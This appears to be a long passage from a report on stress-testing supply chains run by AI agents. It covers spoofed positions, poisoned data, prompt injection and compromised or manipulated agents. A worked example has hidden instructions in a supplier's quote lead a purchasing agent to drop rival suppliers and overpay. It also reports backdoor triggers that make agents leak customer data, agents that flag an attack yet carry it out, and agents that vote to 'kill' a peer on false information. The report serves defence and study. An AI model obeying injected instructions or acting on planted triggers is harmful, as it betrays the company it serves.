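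Timing also matters in attacks on trained models. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) increased a forecasting model's error by up to 2.42 times while altering fewer than 10% of time steps. They targeted moments when the model was confident and the expected error was largest. Corrupting a random 10% of the records would not reproduce that targeting.

The recent work closest to retail concerns recommendations, which affect what customers see. *IndirectAD* (2025) found that fake user profiles could raise a chosen product's exposure in recommender systems even when they made up only 0.05% of the data. If customers then bought more of the product, the sales records would be accurate, and an agent would be right to reorder it. The study measured exposure but did not examine the effect on stock.

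### False positions at sea and on the road

Interference with satellite navigation can make position data missing or false. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, so the receiver can no longer determine its position. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, so the receiver reports the wrong position.

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, looked for spoofing in the positions that more than 367,000 ships broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They searched for impossible movements, such as speeds above 60 knots, that affected several ships in the same area at the same time. They found 31 hotspots. At least 22 showed strong evidence of spoofing, and outside reports supported 13 of those.

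One hotspot was in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* reports that the ship's position had appeared to jump hundreds of miles south and that the crew became disoriented. The salvage took more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues found other ships' reported positions displaced onto the same false line in January, so a shipping company that tracked such patterns could have had months' warning. The jump was obvious, which suggests that even an obvious false position can do damage if the people receiving it have no other position to trust.

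Some ships are affected by false position signals that were not aimed at them. The reported positions of dozens of ships near Gaza jumped to an airport in Jordan, and the timing suggests that air defences were the cause. For a shipping company, this is closer to a random disruption than a deliberate attack, because the military does not adjust its signals to get past the company's checks.

The operator of a sanctioned tanker could hide a visit to a Russian port by switching off the ship's transmitter, but insurers and ports treat a missing signal as a warning sign. Checks designed to find gaps have therefore given attackers a reason to fill the gaps with false data. Raymaker and colleagues identified between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships, depending on how strict the criteria were, whose positions were probably falsified. False positions deceive only distant observers who rely on the broadcast,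 because people in the port can see the ship.

Thieves use the same method on land. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* describes a load of server parts worth about $10 million that was travelling from California to Texas in 2026. A car struck the escort vehicle, and the truck got away. The owners were tracking the load through an app, but investigators found that someone had apparently falsified the coordinates it showed. A stress test that treated the lost escort and the false position as independent failures would make this combination look extremely unlikely.

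André Luiz Ota, who runs the Brazilian tracking-software company Ikonn, says in Estado de Minas' *Falsificação de GPS desafia centrais de rastreamento* (2026) that many control rooms accept any coordinate they receive, so spoofing doesn't set off an alarm as jamming does. He has an interest in making this claim because he sells a remedy, but the tanker and truck cases fit his account.

Official estimates of the cost of losing satellite navigation mostly cover outages rather than false positions. A British government assessment, reported in PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*, put the cost of a seven-day outage at about £1.5 billion for shipping, ports and fishing. In an outage, everyone knows that the positions are missing and can switch to another method. The estimate doesn't show whether a week of plausible false positions would cost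 more or less.

### Independent counts and limits on change

A stock count immediately finds the 80 missing units in the purchasing example, because the attacker changed only the record. It does not correct the inflated sales average, which someone has to recalculate. The count also has to be independent, because counting more often doesn't help if the attacker can alter the result before it reaches the agent.

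Stock counts are harder to evade when their timing is random. If a company counts every 13 weeks, an attacker who knows the schedule has 12 weeks without interruption. If each week instead has a one in 13 chance of a count, the company does the same amount of counting on average but has a 62% chance of interrupting a 12-week attack. As with the guard who moves between depots, random timing doesn't help against an attacker who can read this week's schedule.

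A company can also limit how fast a recorded figure may change. A cap of 5% a week would stop recorded sales from jumping from 100 to 120, but an attacker who raised them by 5% a week would still push them past 120 in the fourth week. Under the same cap, the records would take 15 weeks to show a real doubling of demand like the one in the Beer Game, and customers would face shortages in the meantime. A cap is therefore most useful for slowing false changes until the next count. Asking a person to confirm sudden large changes is probably better than blocking them, as long as there are few enough to check properly.

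### Cross-checks between partners

Comparing two records helps only if the attacker has to falsify both. In the purchasing example, the stock record agrees with the sales record because the software calculates one from the other. The supplier's delivery records also agree, because the supplier delivered 540 units. The payment company's records would not agree, because customers paid for only 400. A tester should ask which partner can observe the quantity that the attacker changed.

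Operators can likewise check a position against sources that don't depend on satellite signals, such as odometers, mobile phone masts, and the radar and visual fixes that Britain's coastguard agency tells mariners to practise. Photographs offer less reassurance than they used to, because thieves now send AI-made pictures of a broken-down truck to explain a delay, according to Keith Lewis of CargoNet in Truck News' *AI demand — and tactics — drive surge in cargo theft*. Even a real photograph is not an independent check if it comes from the person whose story it is supposed to confirm.

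When two sources disagree, the company knows that one is wrong but not which. With a third source, it can use the middle value. If two genuine counts are 100 and 103 units and an attacker reports 1,000, the average is 401 but the middle value is 103. This protection fails if the attacker controls two of the three sources, or one system that supplies two of them.

A different kind of cross-check compares the positions of many ships or trucks. Raymaker and colleagues could separate spoofing from faulty equipment because a regional signal displaces many ships together. Their method excludes errors that affect only one ship, displacements under 5 km and episodes under 30 minutes. These limits reduce false alarms, but they also make the count of hotspots a lower bound. Such a comparison would not detect a thief who falsifies the position of one truck.

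### Training against false data, and the cost of false alarms

A company can also train its forecasting model on altered data, which Agah and colleagues call the most effective defence against attacks of this kind. If θ stands for the model's settings, x for the honest inputs, δ for the attacker's change, y for the correct answer and L for the model's error, the training problem is

min (θ) max (δ) L(θ, x + δ, y)

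This training searches for the settings that do best against the most damaging change, so it has the same form as the defender-attacker models. It also has the same weakness, because the model learns to resist only the changes that the training allows. If training limits δ by size, it may leave out the gradual change that Naveiro's monitor failed to detect.

Making every check stricter can also be expensive, because alarms can disrupt business. Alex Fielding, whose company Privateer sells maritime intelligence, describes a tanker whose reported position jumped from Fujairah, in the United Arab Emirates, to Iran's Kharg Island. Its bank transactions were frozen for 45 days, according to Newsinfo's *Суда внезапно оказались под подозрением*, although the ship had not been to Iran. The false position caused harm by triggering a check, so a stress test should include an attacker who tries to trigger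 alarms, and count what the company loses while it investigates.

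## Agents that an attacker controls or misleads

A false sales record misleads an agent about the facts, but the agent still pursues the company's goals. An attacker can do more with a compromised agent, one they control, impersonate or have misled into serving their own goal.

Conventional tests cover the simpler case of an agent that crashes. A crashed purchasing agent sends no orders, so the company soon notices and can use its stock until someone restarts the agent. A compromised agent keeps working with a valid login, places mostly sensible orders, and may behave well for months until a particular order is worth something to the attacker. If the company takes ten weeks to notice and a day to replace the agent, almost all the damage happens before recovery begins, and a test that measured only from discovery would record a one-day problem.

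### How an attacker reaches an agent

A language model receives its company's instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into that material, for example in a supplier's quotation, and the model may follow them as though they came from the company. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on running agents, points out that the attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because the agent fetches the material itself.

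An injected instruction usually stops affecting an agent when the session ends, but if the agent keeps notes for later sessions, a false note can affect purchases weeks later. Yang and colleagues cite a method that plants such notes just by sending the agent queries, and succeeds 76.8% of the time on average. Attackers can also claim to be a manager, or publish a malicious tool, such as a fake freight calculator, with a description that leads agents to choose it. They can tamper with the model before the company installs it, as with the forecasting models that carry backdoors.

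Delayed attacks are the hardest to test for. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and concluded that no benchmark covers attacks that persist from one session to the next or lie dormant inside a model. The claim about dormant attacks is too strong, since the survey itself describes a benchmark for backdoors in language models. The claim about attacks that persist across sessions is more convincing, and it means that an agent can pass every published test and still act on a planted note a month later.

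### From a supplier's message to a purchase order

Suppose a purchasing agent buys 400 cases of cardboard boxes a week from whichever of three suppliers is cheapest, usually at $15 a case. It is allowed to sign any order below $10,000. One supplier sends a quote of $24 a case that contains hidden instructions to the agent.

1. The agent opens the quotation to find the price, and reads the hidden instructions too.
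2. It follows them and records in its notes that the other two suppliers are no longer approved.
3. A week later, stock runs low. The agent starts a new session, reads its notes and asks only one supplier for a price.
4. It drafts an order for 400 cases at $24, or $9,600, and gives the lack of other approved suppliers as the reason.
5. The ordering system checks the agent's login, its spending limit and the supplier's account. All are valid, so the order goes out.
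6. The boxes arrive, the invoice matches the order, and the company pays.

The company overpays by $3,600 a week, or $187,200 a year, and never runs out of boxes. A crash at any of these steps would instead have delayed one order. The checks in the last two steps fail because they compare the order with the agent's own paperwork. To catch the problem, the company would have to compare the order with something the supplier's message could not change, such as last month's price or a list of approved suppliers that only a person can edit.

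### Compromised agents in a team

Companies often divide work among several agents, so an attacker who controls one may need another to place an order. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) tests this situation with a benchmark called BAD-ACTS. The benchmark contains a list of 238 harmful actions and five simulated teams of agents, one each for planning travel, assisting an individual, writing financial articles, writing software and debating questions. In each run, one compromised agent had to get a colleague to carry out a harmful action while appearing to do its normal job. The researchers tested each agent in the team as the compromised one, and left out cases where it could have done the harm by itself.

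Across eight models, the share of harmful actions that the attacks achieved ranged from 40% with Qwen3 to 82% with Llama 70B. For unauthorised purchases, the category closest to a supply chain, the range was 29% to 87%. Qwen3 was the safest model overall but made unauthorised purchases in 78% of cases, so a good average score does not mean that a model is safe to use for purchasing.

These rates count an action as achieved if the attack worked from at least one position in the team, so they apply to an attacker who knows which agent to take over. A fault that struck an agent at random would do harm less often.

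Nöther and colleagues also tried two fixed attacks, in which they added a malicious instruction either to the user's request or to the output of a tool:

| Model | Compromised agent | Instruction in the request | Instruction from a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 82% | 64% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 | 71% | 60% | 59% |
| Llama 8B | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Mistral | 59% | 58% | 38% |
| Command-R | 49% | 36% | 14% |
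| Qwen3 | 40% | 41% | 38% |

They conclude that a compromised agent manipulates the other agents much more effectively than a fixed instruction does. The comparison probably overstates the compromised agent's advantage, because it could try from every position in the team. With Qwen3, there was hardly any difference.

In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on teams of agents organised in different ways. Their benchmark has 300 cases covering six types of attack, set in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. They ran it on ten models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two versions of Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek-R1 32B, Mixtral, two sizes of Qwen3, and Llama 3.1 8B. When agents handed work to one another freely, attacks that falsely attributed a request to someone in authority succeeded 82% of the time on average. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded 27% of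 the time when a central agent directed the others, and 56% when the agents took fixed turns.

For GPT-4o on its own, those last two figures were 8% and 50%, so a company cannot learn how safe its team of purchasing agents is by testing the model outside the team. Central direction has a drawback, because an attacker who compromises the directing agent can misdirect all the others. One agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious but still deleted them, so recognising an attack was not always enough to stop it.

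Neither benchmark includes a supply chain, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these percentages are poor estimates of how often a current agent would fail. The differences between team structures and between types of harm are more likely to last, but a company would still have to measure them on its own system.

### Hidden triggers

Backdoors work in agents as well as in forecasting models. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied this with agents that handle customer requests for a simulated shop. They trained the agents on about 4,000 examples of good service and added a few poisoned ones, in which a harmless-looking phrase came just before the agent sent customer data to an outsider. They then counted how often the trained agent leaked data when the phrase appeared:

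| Poisoned examples | Tasks in which the agent leaked data |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0% |
| 80 | 1% |
| 100 | 97% |

A tester who stopped at 80 would have concluded that the agent was nearly immune.

The poisoned agents did their ordinary work as well as clean ones. Rewarding one of them for completing tasks raised its success rate from 35% to 45%, but it still leaked data in 99.6% of tasks that contained the trigger. In another experiment, training a poisoned agent on up to 5,000 further clean examples left its leak rate above 90%. Half of that agent's original training data was poisoned, so the leaking may be easier to remove when the share is smaller.

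Screening did not help much. The best of four programs that looked for poisoned examples found 8% of them and also flagged 52% of the clean ones. A detector that examined changes in the model's internal settings caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks.

An attacker can influence a model's training without access to the training data. Companies often have a large model produce examples for training a smaller one, and Boisvert and colleagues planted an instruction in a tool that the large model used. Training on those examples raised the rate at which the small model obeyed the same instruction from 17% to 100%.

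The experiments used Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, which are small and old by late 2026 standards. Larger models in that range were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples, the smallest model leaked data in 47% of tasks and the three larger ones in more than 99%.

### Malicious content, random targets

Some recent tests combine a deliberate attack with a random choice of victim. Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, describe a system that attaches a monitoring program to each agent in a team. The monitors check the agents' work against the needs of their roles, and a separate agent replaces any that stop responding or repeatedly fail the checks. Lee and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 mini on two sets of software-writing tasks. They shut agents down, randomly garbled their instructions or outputs, or replaced these with malicious versions:

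| Disturbance | Desktop software: tests passed | Affected agents detected | Web software: tests passed | Affected agents detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | – | 60% | – |
| Agents shut down | 71% | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| Garbled instructions | 65% | 84% | 53% | 94% |
| Malicious role instructions | 64% | 93% | 48% | 91% |
| Malicious task instructions | 53% | 52% | 54% | 92% |
| Garbled outputs | 68% | 82% | 54% | 75% |
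| Malicious outputs | 52% | 56% | 44% | 60% |

The monitors detected every agent that had shut down, which is easy because such agents stop answering. They detected only slightly more than half of the agents that produced malicious outputs, and those outputs did more damage than garbled ones on both sets of tasks. This is good evidence that plausible falsehoods are harder to handle than noise.

The experiment does not show what happens when an attacker chooses which agent to hit. In the attack scenarios, each agent independently has a 20% chance of being the target, the same as when the researchers garble instructions at random. Take a supply chain with five agents, where compromising the buyer would cost $50,000 and compromising any of the other four would cost $1,000. Random selection hits one agent on average, and the expected loss is

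0.2 × $50,000 + 4 × 0.2 × $1,000 = $10,800

An attacker who can choose one agent to compromise will always choose the buyer, causing a loss of $50,000. The random test would understate this loss by nearly four-fifths, no matter how realistic the malicious messages were.

Lee and colleagues also assume that the monitors and the agent that replaces others are always available, and they leave failures of these parts to other safeguards. This is reasonable for random faults, but an attacker who understood the system would want to compromise these parts because they decide which agents stay in the team.

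### Hard bargaining and manipulation

A supplier can get a high price from a purchasing agent through ordinary bargaining, without attacking it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a useful benchmark for such bargaining. In December 2025, the company gave the agents of 69 employees $100 each and let them trade the employees' belongings without human approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

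In parallel runs, Anthropic randomly gave some employees a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. An Opus seller dealing with a Haiku buyer got $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 when both sides used Opus. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Employees with the weaker model rated their deals as equally fair, so a company using a weaker model could lose money without knowing it.

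Better bargaining explains these losses without any deception. Manipulation is different because the seller gives the agent false information or tries to make it disobey the company it works for. To measure the effect of manipulation, a tester should compare a manipulative seller with an equally skilled honest one. If a manipulative seller got $30 where the honest Opus seller got $24.18, the manipulation would have cost the buyer $5.82. Comparing the $30 with $18.63 instead would give $11.37, which wrongly includes the loss from weaker bargaining.

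*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a Microsoft simulation in which agents buy from restaurants and contractors. Some sellers' descriptions included invented awards, fake reviews, false warnings about competitors or injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted virtually all of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although strong injected instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and a small Qwen3 model were much easier to manipulate, and injected instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest seller.

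Here the more capable models were generally safer, whereas in BAD-ACTS a larger model was often easier to misuse. This may be partly because BAD-ACTS used the same model for the compromised agent and its colleagues, so a more capable victim also faced a more capable attacker. That cannot be the only reason, because the fixed instructions also worked better on Llama 70B than on Llama 8B. The evidence does not support assuming that a newer model will be either safer or more vulnerable.

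Buyers that resisted manipulation still bought poorly. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time, and in some conditions Sonnet 4.5 never chose a later one. A supplier could exploit this by answering faster than its competitors, without making any false statement that a security check could detect. The market was also static, so neither buyers nor dishonest sellers learned from earlier deals. A real supplier who negotiates with the same agent every week would have many chances to learn what works.

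Anthropic gave people that kind of repeated access to a Claude agent that ran an office shop. In the first phase, staff talked the agent into selling goods at a loss, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase with newer models, better tools and a second agent as chief executive. The shop began to make money and dealt much better with honest customers, but staff who set out to trick it still could. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one of them claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", the shopkeeping agent announced that Mihir himself had been elected to run the business, and the people overseeing the project had to step in.

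Testing the shop only with honest customers would have shown Anthropic the improvement but not the remaining weakness. The customers were colleagues having fun in an office, so the test is weak evidence of how often real suppliers would try to mislead an agent.

### Permissions, caps and approval

The box-buying example has several points at which a company could stop the attack, and each has a price in speed.

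The most basic protection is to give each agent only the permissions its job requires. Yang and colleagues warn that companies often grant broad permissions and long-lasting passwords so that agents can finish their tasks. If the purchasing agent cannot change the list of approved suppliers, and the ordering system checks every choice against that list, the planted note no longer removes competitors. But a genuine new supplier must then wait for a person to approve it. If approval takes a week, a back-up supplier that could have started in three weeks starts in four, and the stock may run out before then.

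Permissions alone don't stop a compromised agent from persuading another agent that has the permissions it lacks. In BAD-ACTS, compromised agents succeeded only in this way. An agent that can place orders therefore needs independent evidence that an order is needed, such as a stock level it has read itself.

A spending cap limits the damage even if nobody detects the attack. With a cap of $7,000 a week on boxes, the dishonest supplier could charge at most $17.50 a case for 400 cases, and the weekly overpayment would fall from $3,600 to $1,000. The cap has to cover the weekly total, because an attacker can split one large order into several small ones. The cap also blocks legitimate orders when demand jumps. If the company suddenly needed 800 cases at the normal price, the agent could buy only 466 before someone raised the cap. An attacker could also use up the allowance to cause a shortage.

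Separating data from instructions deals with prompt injection more directly. One agent, which cannot place orders, reads the supplier's quotation and passes on only a price, a quantity and a delivery date. A second agent places the order without seeing the supplier's text. An instruction to drop the other suppliers doesn't reach the second agent because it doesn't fit any of these fields. False prices still get through, as do any wrong numbers that the first agent is misled into reporting. The extra step takes little time for routine quotations but delays unusual ones. For example, a person has to read a warning that the factory will close for two weeks, because there is no field for it.

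A monitoring agent can watch the messages between agents and stop the work if it suspects an attack. In BAD-ACTS, this cut the success of attacks by 27% with GPT-4.1 and by 63% with Mistral, though the attackers did not adapt to the monitor. When there was no attacker, plans were no worse with the monitor than without it, which suggests that false alarms were rare. In a supply chain, each false alarm would hold up an order until someone had investigated.

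Human approval is the slowest of these protections. C.H. Robinson's agents produce a freight quote in two or three minutes, and an hour's wait for a signature would remove most of that advantage. Suppose a company's agents place 200 orders a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes ten hours. Checking only the 20 orders above $5,000 takes one hour, but an attacker who knows the threshold will stay below it. Adding a random tenth of the other 180 takes another 54 minutes. If the attacker places 20 small false orders, the chance that at least one reaches a reviewer is

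1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

If reviewers recognise only half of the false orders they see, the chance of catching one falls to 64%.

Replacing the human reviewer with another agent saves time but may lose the protection of human review. In Project Vend, the agent acting as chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper agent and, as Anthropic noted, shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic did not let the shopkeeper agent pay suppliers itself, so a person had to make every purchase.

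Even a human reviewer can be misled by the material she is given. In the box example, the agent justifies the $9,600 order by saying that no other supplier is approved, which seems sensible. To discover that this is false, she would have to open the supplier list or ask for a second quotation. With three minutes per order, she can do that for only a few.

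## Attacks on coordination between agents

A coordination attack exploits the way agents respond to one another. Each agent acts sensibly on the information it receives, but the group fails, so a company can lose money even if it has secured every agent. The attacker may need only to send the kinds of orders, bookings and messages that the agents normally handle. Testing the agents one at a time would miss the problem because each would pass.

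### Phantom orders and tied-up stock

A phantom order is one that the buyer does not intend to take in full. Suppose a chip factory makes 1,000 units a week and has two customers who need 500 each. If orders exceed capacity, the factory divides its output in proportion to the size of each order. An attacker orders 1,000 units through a shell company. Orders then total 2,000, so each genuine customer gets only 250.

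A customer's agent can get a larger share by ordering more than it needs. If one of the two customers' agents orders 1,000 units, it gets 400 and the other gets 200, so the other has good reason to do the same. The factory then receives orders for 3,000 units, including the attacker's, when its genuine customers need only 1,000, and it may start to expand. The attacker can wait until the factory has committed money to the expansion and then cancel its order.

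Buyers can cause the same damage without any attacker. In *deepbullwhip*, Arief (2026) describes how a moderate rise in demand for home-working electronics led to panic ordering and double-booked factory capacity during the chip shortage of 2020–2022. A glut followed, and memory prices had fallen by double-digit percentages by 2023. The conditions for phantom orders have since returned. In *System builders are panic-buying memory*, Maruccia reports that computer makers such as Asus and MSI have been stockpiling memory chips. In *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, Herbst (2026) reports that the head of the memory company Team Group expects the worst of the current shortage to last until mid-2027. Neither report shows that buyers are placing orders they intend to cancel, but when buyers are already ordering too much, an attacker's phantom order would be hard to pick out.

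The factory could allocate its production according to past purchases instead of current orders. The shell company would then get nothing, but a genuine new customer would get nothing either. A cancellation fee is fairer to newcomers, though it deters only attackers who expect to gain less than the fee.

Reservations can tie up stock in a similar way. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 units and lets buyers' agents hold stock for 24 hours before paying. An attacker reserves 600 units, lets the reservation lapse and immediately reserves them again. The stock record is accurate and no stock has left the warehouse, but other customers can buy only 400 units. If 5% of honest reservations lapse at random, the warehouse can compensate by accepting reservations for 1,050 units. Those 50 extra units are far too few to offset the 600 that the attacker reserves and never buys.

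In 2016, the ride-hailing company Uber sued its Indian rival Ola, accusing it of using fake accounts to make more than 400,000 false bookings with Uber's drivers. Ola denied this. Shorter reservation holds would not stop such an attacker, since software can renew a reservation every two hours as easily as every day, and they would harm an honest buyer whose manager takes a day to approve a purchase. A deposit works better because its cost grows with the amount of stock the attacker ties up.

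### False identities and unreliable messages

Many protections assume that different accounts belong to different people. Suppose 11 carriers report how long trucks are waiting at a port, and routing agents use the median, about two days. An attacker registers 12 false carriers, and each reports a wait of ten days. The median of the 23 reports rises to ten days. Every routing agent sends its trucks to the next port, which becomes congested. Computer scientists call this use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Checking logins doesn't help, because all 12 accounts have valid ones. Requiring a $2,000 deposit for each account would raise the cost of the attack to $24,000, but it would also keep out some small carriers.

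Delaying a message can do harm even when the message is true. Suppose a purchasing agent orders 500 cases and, if it hears nothing for 24 hours, orders the same amount from a back-up supplier. An attacker delays the first supplier's confirmation for 25 hours, and 1,000 cases arrive. A network fault could cause the same mistake, but it would affect large and small orders alike, while an attacker can delay only the confirmations for large orders of goods that spoil quickly. The agent could cancel the first order before placing the second, but the attacker could delay the cancellation too.

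An attacker can also tell different agents different things. A seller's agent with 500 units might promise all of them to each of three buyers, whose agents then sensibly release their back-up suppliers. The cargo thieves who change a delivery address after pickup also rely on conflicting messages, which leave the driver with one address and the shipper with another. *Secure by Design*, an opinion article from Logistics Viewpoints that describes no incidents, lists impersonation, delayed or altered messages and conflicting recommendations among the main weaknesses of supply chains run by several agents.

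### What Byzantine agreement guarantees

Computer scientists have studied conflicting messages since around 1980, when Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport worked out when a group can agree although some of its members lie. They later named the problem after a story about Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must decide together whether to attack. A method for Byzantine agreement has to guarantee two things:

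1. All the honest participants reach the same decision.
2. If the participant who sends the original message is honest, they all act on that message.

Suppose a food manufacturer's agent tells warehouses whether to ship or hold a batch that may be contaminated. With two warehouses, A and B, one liar can prevent agreement. A hears "ship" from the manufacturer, while B claims that the manufacturer said "hold". A cannot tell whether the manufacturer sent two different messages or B is lying about the one it received.

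Adding a third warehouse, C, solves the problem. Each warehouse tells the other two which order it received, then follows the majority. If the manufacturer's agent honestly sends "hold" but C falsely reports "ship", A and B each count two holds and one ship, so both hold. If the manufacturer's agent lies, sending "ship" to A and B but "hold" to C, all three warehouses count two ships and one hold, so all three ship.

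In general, a group that has to tolerate f faulty participants without using signatures needs at least

n = 3f + 1

participants in total. That means four for one faulty participant, seven for two and ten for three. Digital signatures remove this requirement if messages always arrive within a known time, because B can no longer invent a message from the manufacturer. If the attacker can also delay messages for an unknown time, the group needs 3f + 1 participants again, even with signatures.

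The formula applies to all faulty participants, whatever made them faulty. An attacker who registers four false identities in a group of ten exceeds the limit of three. Ten agents that run on one model may offer much less protection than ten independent ones, since a message that misleads one may mislead the rest.

Agents can agree on a message that is false. When the manufacturer's agent lied, the three warehouses followed the method correctly and all shipped a batch that may have been contaminated. Someone would have to test the food to find out whether it is safe. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents in a simulation by the startup Emergence accepted false information from one another without checking it, then collectively voted to "kill" another agent on the basis of that information.

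### Agents that disrupt one another without an attacker

Even honest agents with reliable messages can coordinate badly. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* tested coordination among such agents by putting a language-model agent in each of the four roles of the Beer Game. It compared their costs over 25 weeks with those of 12 groups of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people in total. The best configuration used a small model, Qwen-3 4B, with shared information and a spending limit, and its costs were up to 80% lower than the students'. Without these aids, costs were still 77% lower with Qwen-3 4B and 33% lower with GPT-5 mini.

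The average hides a great deal of variation. The researchers ran each model 30 times with the same instructions and the same customer demand. These are the results without the extra aids:

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

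The researchers call the underlying pattern agent bullwhip. Unlike the ordinary bullwhip effect, which appears within a single game, agent bullwhip concerns how much the same order varies when the whole game is repeated. Let V(k, t) be the variance, across repeated runs, of the order that stage k places in week t, with stages numbered from the retailer towards the factory. Agent bullwhip occurs when this variance grows from one stage to the next or from one week to the next:

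V(k, t) > V(k − 1, t) or V(k, t + 1) > V(k, t)

With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer ordered nearly the same amount in every run. The distributor's and factory's orders varied widely between runs, and the variation grew over the weeks. A slightly larger order in week 3 changes the stock and backlog that every later decision depends on. The variation persisted when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so it came from the agents' own decisions.

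In tests, asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer did not reduce the variation. Voting removes random errors, but these agents also made systematic ones, such as overreacting to a backlog or failing to account for goods already on the way, and the same model tends to repeat those errors across its answers.

Capping total spending by agents at twice total customer demand worked better. Qwen-3 4B's average cost fell by 22% and its highest cost by 45%, while the variation in its cost fell from 26% to 12% of the average. Elsewhere the paper gives a saving of only 3% for this model, so the effect on average cost is uncertain.

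Further training also helped. The researchers had the model play many simulated games and reinforced decisions that led to lower costs than the same role had in the same week of other games. Average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, the highest cost fell from 2,847 to 1,353, and the variation fell to 13%. The training worked only when all four roles trained a single shared model. When each role trained a separate model on that role's own costs, the results were worse than with no training, which is discouraging for supply chains whose stages belong to different companies.

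### Could an attacker exploit the variation?

The Beer Game study did not include an attacker, so its implications for attacks are an inference. If a small accidental difference in a retailer's order can grow into a large one at the factory, a small false order probably can too. The attacker would not need to falsify anything at the factory.

Normal variation could also hide the attack. Suppose a false order raises the cost of a game by 400. With Qwen-3 4B, that is about one standard deviation, so one expensive game would not be good evidence of an attack. If the attack leaves the variation unchanged, a tester would need about nine games with the attack and nine without it for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. With GPT-5 mini, the tester would need about 157 of each. A company can't rerun last month without the false order, so it has only one history to examine.

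The same variation makes the result of an attack harder for the attacker to predict. A thief who needs a warehouse to be full on a certain day may find the agents too erratic to steer, but a saboteur who only wants to raise costs can accept almost any result. Reducing the variation would make attacks easier to detect, but might also make them easier to plan.

Sharing information has a similar drawback. When a central program told all four agents what customers had bought that week, costs fell by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. An attacker who falsified the sales figure would mislead all four at once.

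### How delay multiplies a disturbance

Arief's simulation software, deepbullwhip, shows how strongly the amplification depends on delay. Its agents follow a fixed ordering formula, so there is no agent bullwhip in it. For a single stage that faces steady but random demand and forecasts from the average of the last p weeks, orders vary more than demand by a factor of at least

1 + 2(L + 1)/p + 2(L + 1)²/p²

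where L is the delivery delay in weeks and the factor compares variances. With ten weeks of data, it is 1.78 for a two-week delay, 2.5 for four weeks and almost 7 for twelve. An attacker who holds up deliveries or messages can therefore increase the swings in orders without placing a false order. Each stage also amplifies the swings it receives from the stage below, so the factors multiply.

Arief used the software to simulate a chip supply chain with delays of 2, 4, 12 and 8 weeks at its four stages:

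| Supply chain and demand | Variance of final stage's orders ÷ variance of demand |
|---|---|
| Beer Game, two-week delay at every stage | 10 |
| Chip supply chain, computer-generated demand | 429 |
| Chip supply chain, 60 months of real chip sales | 66,076 |

The standard deviation of the last stage's orders is about 21 times that of demand in the second row and 257 times in the third. The real figures include the pandemic and a 2019 downturn, which the generated ones do not imitate. A stress test that uses only smooth, artificial demand could therefore greatly underestimate how far a false order might spread. However, the gap may be exaggerated because chipmakers' sales already include some of their customers' panic ordering.

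Agents can dampen the swings by ordering only part of what the formula recommends. Ordering 30% of the gap between target and actual stock cut the amplification on generated demand from 427 to 16. But the last stage had enough stock in only 50% of weeks, down from 80%, and the first stage almost never had enough. The simulation assumes unlimited capacity, so it can't show how rationing leads buyers to inflate their orders.

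### Attacking the agents that help

Agents that cooperate well help a colleague in trouble, and an attacker can exploit this. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested such an attack on teams of learned agents fighting battles in the video game StarCraft II. The attack has three steps:

1. It predicts when an attack would do the most lasting damage.
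2. At that moment, it forces one agent, chosen at random, to take the worst action available.
3. It works out which teammates will change their behaviour most in response, and forces those agents to act badly for the next few steps.

The table shows the teams' average win rate over six battles. The single-agent attacks come from programs trained to find damaging moves, but they target only one agent at a time.

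| The team's training | No attack | Random attack | Single-agent attacks | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Against random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
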